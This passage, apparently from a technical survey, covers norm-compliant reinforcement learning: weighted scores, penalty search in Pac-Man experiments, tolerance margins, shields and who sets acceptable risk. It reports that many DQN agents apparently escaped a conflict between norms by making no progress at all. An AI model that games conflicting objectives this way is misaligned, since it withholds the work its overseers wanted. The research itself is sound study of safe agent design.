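score = J / J_max + the sum over all norms of bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾ · (1 − Nᵢ / Nᵢ,max)

J is the agent's average reward, and J_max is the highest possible reward. Nᵢ is the average number of times the agent breaks norm i in a run, and Nᵢ,max is the highest possible number. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The base b, which is at least 1, sets how steeply priorities rise from one rank to the next. At b = 1, reward and all the norms have equal weight. If b is large enough, the score reproduces the strict ordering.

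Suppose the parked car's trip would earn the maximum reward, the only norm has rank 1, and at most one collision can occur. Driving scores 1 + b(1 − p), where p is the probability of a collision, and parking scores b. The difference is 1 − bp, so the car drives if p is below 1/b.

| Risk of collision | b = 10 | b = 10,000 | Strict ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | park | park | park |
| 0.1% | drive | park | park |
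| 0.0001% | drive | drive | park |

With b = 10, the car would accept any risk below 10%, which nobody would want on a real road. So a base that works in a game can be far too low elsewhere.

The base also determines how violations of one norm trade off against violations of the norm ranked just below it. At b = 10, the score improves overall even if violations of the higher-ranked norm rise by 1 percentage point, as long as violations of the lower-ranked one fall by more than 10 points. These percentages are shares of the maximum possible number of violations, so that maximum also affects the weights. In the maze that Neufeld and colleagues used, Pac-Man can eat four ghosts, two of them orange. Eating one orange ghost counts as a quarter of the possible violations when all ghosts are off limits, but half when only orange ones are.

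### Searching for the penalties

The experiments used a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The norm bases combined four norms:

- Vegan: do not eat ghosts.
- A permission to eat blue ghosts, which turns "vegan" into "vegetarian".
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- A contrary-to-duty obligation to stop for one move after eating a ghost.

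"Hungry" outranks "vegan" and directly conflicts with it. The agents learned with neural networks, using deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly in small steps.

For each norm base, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000, using a search program that chose sets based on earlier results. They trained five agents with each set, tested each agent over 1,000 games, and scored the results with b = 10. This method takes far less memory than the ordered bolt but a lot of computing time. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one core, so a search with 500 such agents would take about 2,500 core-hours.

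Under the vegan norm alone, heavier penalties reduced both violations and points until both leveled off, and the search settled on a penalty of 1,637. When "hungry" and "vegan" conflicted, too heavy a vegan penalty made Pac-Man break "hungry", the more important norm, more often. Heavy penalties for either norm also lowered the score. As a check, Neufeld and colleagues ran the search on the merchant's map. The penalties it found differed from those of the ordered bolt but led to the same policy.

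To see how much b matters, they took the penalties they had already tried for "hungry" and "vegetarian" together and picked the best set for each value of b. Raising b improved compliance with the higher-ranked hungry norm slightly, but Pac-Man broke the vegetarian norm much more, eating many more forbidden ghosts and earning more points from them. The strictest ordering was therefore a poor choice even for someone who cared mainly about the norms.

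### Single and conflicting norms

For the final results, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents for each norm base and method, and tested each over 10,000 games. In the rows without norms, the fourth column counts all ghosts.

| Norms | Method | Hungry violations per game | Forbidden ghosts per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
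| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.02 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
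| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan and stop | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan and stop | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan agents show no sign of overcaution. With DQN, their score fell by 621 points, less than the 742 points per game that the agents without norms earned from ghosts, and their win rate rose. Without any guard, these agents ate 9 ghosts per 1,000 games, while the guarded Q-learning agent ate 43 in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid.

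The vegetarian PPO agents were too cautious in a different way. The norms allowed them to eat blue ghosts, but they ate only 0.73 per game, while the DQN agents ate 1.90. Neufeld and colleagues think the PPO agents had more trouble telling the ghosts apart.

When "hungry" and "vegan" conflict, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost. The PPO agents nearly always did this and won 82% of their games. The DQN agents won 18%. They reached 100 points without eating a ghost in 41% of games and ate a ghost in roughly 9%, and rarely did both in the same game. In about half of their games they must have broken neither norm, which is possible only if Pac-Man never reached 100 points. Many DQN agents had apparently learned to avoid the conflict by making no progress.

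This failure depends on the learning method as well as the norms. The search tuned the penalties for PPO, so they may not have suited DQN. Adding the permission to eat blue ghosts removed the conflict, because eating a blue ghost satisfies both norms, and the DQN agents then won 89% of their games. They won 77% when the norm base contained the duty to stop instead of this permission. Since each norm base had its own penalties, the added duty may not have caused the improvement.

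The search can also miss good penalties. For "hungry" and "vegetarian" with DQN, a second set cut violations of "hungry" from 0.17 to 0.08 per game and forbidden ghosts from 0.21 to 0.05, while losing only 41 points. This set scores clearly better with b = 10 than the one the search selected. Five agents per set may be too few to rank the penalties reliably.

Agents that learned from images of the game did well under the vegan norm, but training failed when "hungry" and "vegan" conflicted. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes long after the missed opportunity, so the link between the two is hard to learn.

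### Tolerance in the choice of action

Alcaraz relaxes the ordering at a later point, when the trained agent chooses an action. In δ-lexicographic selection, the designer sets a tolerance δ for the compliance Q-value, and the agent keeps every action for which

Q_N(s,a) ≥ (highest Q_N in state s) − δ

Among these actions it takes the one with the highest task Q-value. If δ is 0, this is the strict ordering. Alcaraz's example has three actions:

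| Action | Q_N | Task Q-value | Kept at δ = 0 | Kept at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | yes | yes |
| b | −1 | 20 | no | no |
| c | −0.2 | 15 | no | yes |

The strict agent takes action a. The relaxed agent takes c, accepting 0.2 expected violations for 5 more points. It would also take c for only 0.01 more points, because the margin does not depend on how much reward is at stake. An agent with a penalty for violations would compare the violations with the reward gained.

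Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst Q_N. At 10%, the margin here is 0.1, so the agent takes a. But if a fourth action had a Q_N of −10, the margin would grow to 1 and the agent would take b. A fixed margin is safer because an option that nobody would choose can't make a serious violation acceptable by widening it.

Alcaraz compared strict and relaxed agents in four versions of the taxi task. In three of them, both agents learned to comply. In the fourth, which had a shortcut across a pavement tile, only the relaxed agent (δ = 1) took the shortcut. The tolerance therefore works as intended in this simple case, but the task contains only one useful violation, so we can't tell from it how an agent would behave when it meets several.

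### How small tolerances add up

The margin δ applies separately at every step, so it doesn't limit the total number of violations. Suppose the delivery robot passes ten lawns, and crossing each one saves 3 points and breaks one norm. Q_N is calculated as if the robot will comply as well as it can afterwards, so each crossing counts as a single violation. With δ = 1, the robot crosses all ten lawns and commits ten violations.

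Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, prove how to limit the total. If the agent may lose up to η at each step, the discounted loss over the run is at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

To keep the total within D, the designer should therefore set η = (1 − γ)D. With Alcaraz's discount factor of 0.99 and D set to one violation, η is 0.01. That limit is safe, but it rules out the pavement shortcut because the shortcut adds a whole violation in one step. A per-step margin loose enough to allow that one tile would be too loose to limit violations across ten lawns.

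A single allowance for the whole run avoids this dilemma. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, find the policy with the best secondary result among those whose primary cost stays within D of the minimum. In terms of norms, the agent solves

maximize J(π) subject to N(π) ≤ (fewest possible violations) + D

With D = 1, the robot crosses one lawn. Measuring avoidable loss means solving the same problem with the allowance set to the guarded agent's violations. Miura and colleagues point out that methods that apply a margin at each step can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the allowance.

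The best policy may have to choose at random. If the allowance D is 0.3 and there is one lawn, the robot should cross it on 30% of its trips. This uses the full allowance, but it is hard to explain to the lawn's owner why the robot obeyed the norm yesterday and broke it today. Designers can insist on a policy without randomness, but it earns somewhat less reward and is much harder to compute.

A guard can also enforce an allowance while the agent runs, if it keeps a tally. Heck and colleagues define incurred risk as the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest policy. Their optimistic shield does not intervene until the total risk passes the threshold, while their pessimistic shield intervenes until the agent has behaved safely enough. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues does not track past risk, which keeps the computation manageable but gives it the same weakness as a margin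 that resets at every step.

Huemer identifies a version of this problem in moral theories. If a theory permits any act with a risk below 0.1%, it permits two acts with a risk of 0.06% each but forbids the pair, whose combined risk is about 0.12%. A single allowance for the whole run prevents this contradiction within a run, but the designer still has to decide what counts as one run. A car that gets a fresh allowance for every trip can accumulate a large risk over a year.

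### A margin on the violation count

The simplest change to a fewest-violation guard is to permit every action within a margin m of the lowest count:

G(s) = the actions a in A(s) for which V(s,a) ≤ (lowest count in state s) + m

The most similar published method is the δ-shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), which permits an action if its probability of staying safe is at least δ times that of the safest action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares this relative threshold with an absolute one. If the safest action has a 75% chance of avoiding harm and the threshold is 0.6, the relative version permits actions with at least a 45% chance, while the absolute version requires at least 60%. The absolute version is better in critical states, but it may leave no permitted action. For violation counts, the margin has to be added rather than multiplied, because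 the lowest count is often 0 and any multiple of 0 is 0.

Violation counts are whole numbers, so a margin below 1 has no effect and a margin of 1 is already large. In the toy model with five actions, where each norm forbids an action with probability 0.1, it changes the expected size of the permitted set as follows:

| Norms in force | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
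| 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With one norm, the guard permits everything, so it has no effect. At the delivery robot's fork, it permits both routes, and the robot always takes the lawn. This recovers the 3 points lost when the road has one or two narrow stretches, but adds a violation when the road is clean.

The guard still does not look ahead. In the earlier example, the robot breaks five norms at the third step if it takes the courtyard, and two in total if it takes the towpath. Neither route breaks a norm at the start, so a guard with any margin permits both, and the robot takes the courtyard for its higher reward. If Q_N counts broken norms, δ-lexicographic selection with δ = 1 rejects the courtyard because it leads to three more violations than the towpath. Q_N can also represent a 1% risk of a violation, so the designer can choose a δ between 0 and 1.

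The margin's greatest danger comes from counting all norms equally. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the robot, and the robot can swerve onto an empty road without breaking any norm. Driving on breaks one norm, "do not collide with people". With m = 1 the guard permits both actions, and the robot hits the pedestrian if that is quicker. A designer who wants a margin therefore needs to weight the norms first, or exclude the serious ones from the margin.

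### Who chooses the tolerance

Any positive tolerance lets an agent break some norm that it could have obeyed, and somebody has to decide how much tolerance is acceptable. Alcaraz raises this objection to a related method that accepts every action whose Q-value is above a fixed threshold, and says the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls that method "absolute thresholding" and the use of a margin below the best value "absolute slacking". The objection applies to both, because the designer also has to choose the margin, δ. Alcaraz also reports a reply from Makarova and Abbas, who say that engineers would base such thresholds on empirical studies and risk assessments.

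A stronger reply is that a designer who counts violations has already chosen weights without stating them. Counting gives a collision the same weight as a tire track, and lets three overlapping norms about grass outweigh one about people. A strict ordering with zero tolerance is also a choice of weights, since it gives up everything ranked lower to avoid even the smallest risk of violating the top norm.

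The reply shows that designers have to choose, but it does not justify any particular choice. A strict guard at least never permits a violation when the agent has an action that avoids one, and an operator can promise this to the public. If the guard has a tolerance, the operator has to defend each violation as worth what it gained. Where a norm is a legal duty, the designer may have no authority to trade it for reward, and the proper remedy is then an exception in the norm base.

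Wray and colleagues also let both the ranking and the margin of tolerance depend on the state. In their example, a semi-autonomous car allows no margin on its preference for self-driving roads when the driver is tired, but when the driver is alert, it puts travel time first and may allow some margin. Similarly, a delivery robot could have a margin on an empty street but none near a school.

Whatever method sets the number, the designer should state it as a concrete trade-off before anyone approves it. In the parked car example, b = 10,000 means the agent may accept a collision risk of up to 1 in 10,000 to complete one trip. Passengers, insurers and regulators can dispute that figure without knowing how the agent learned.
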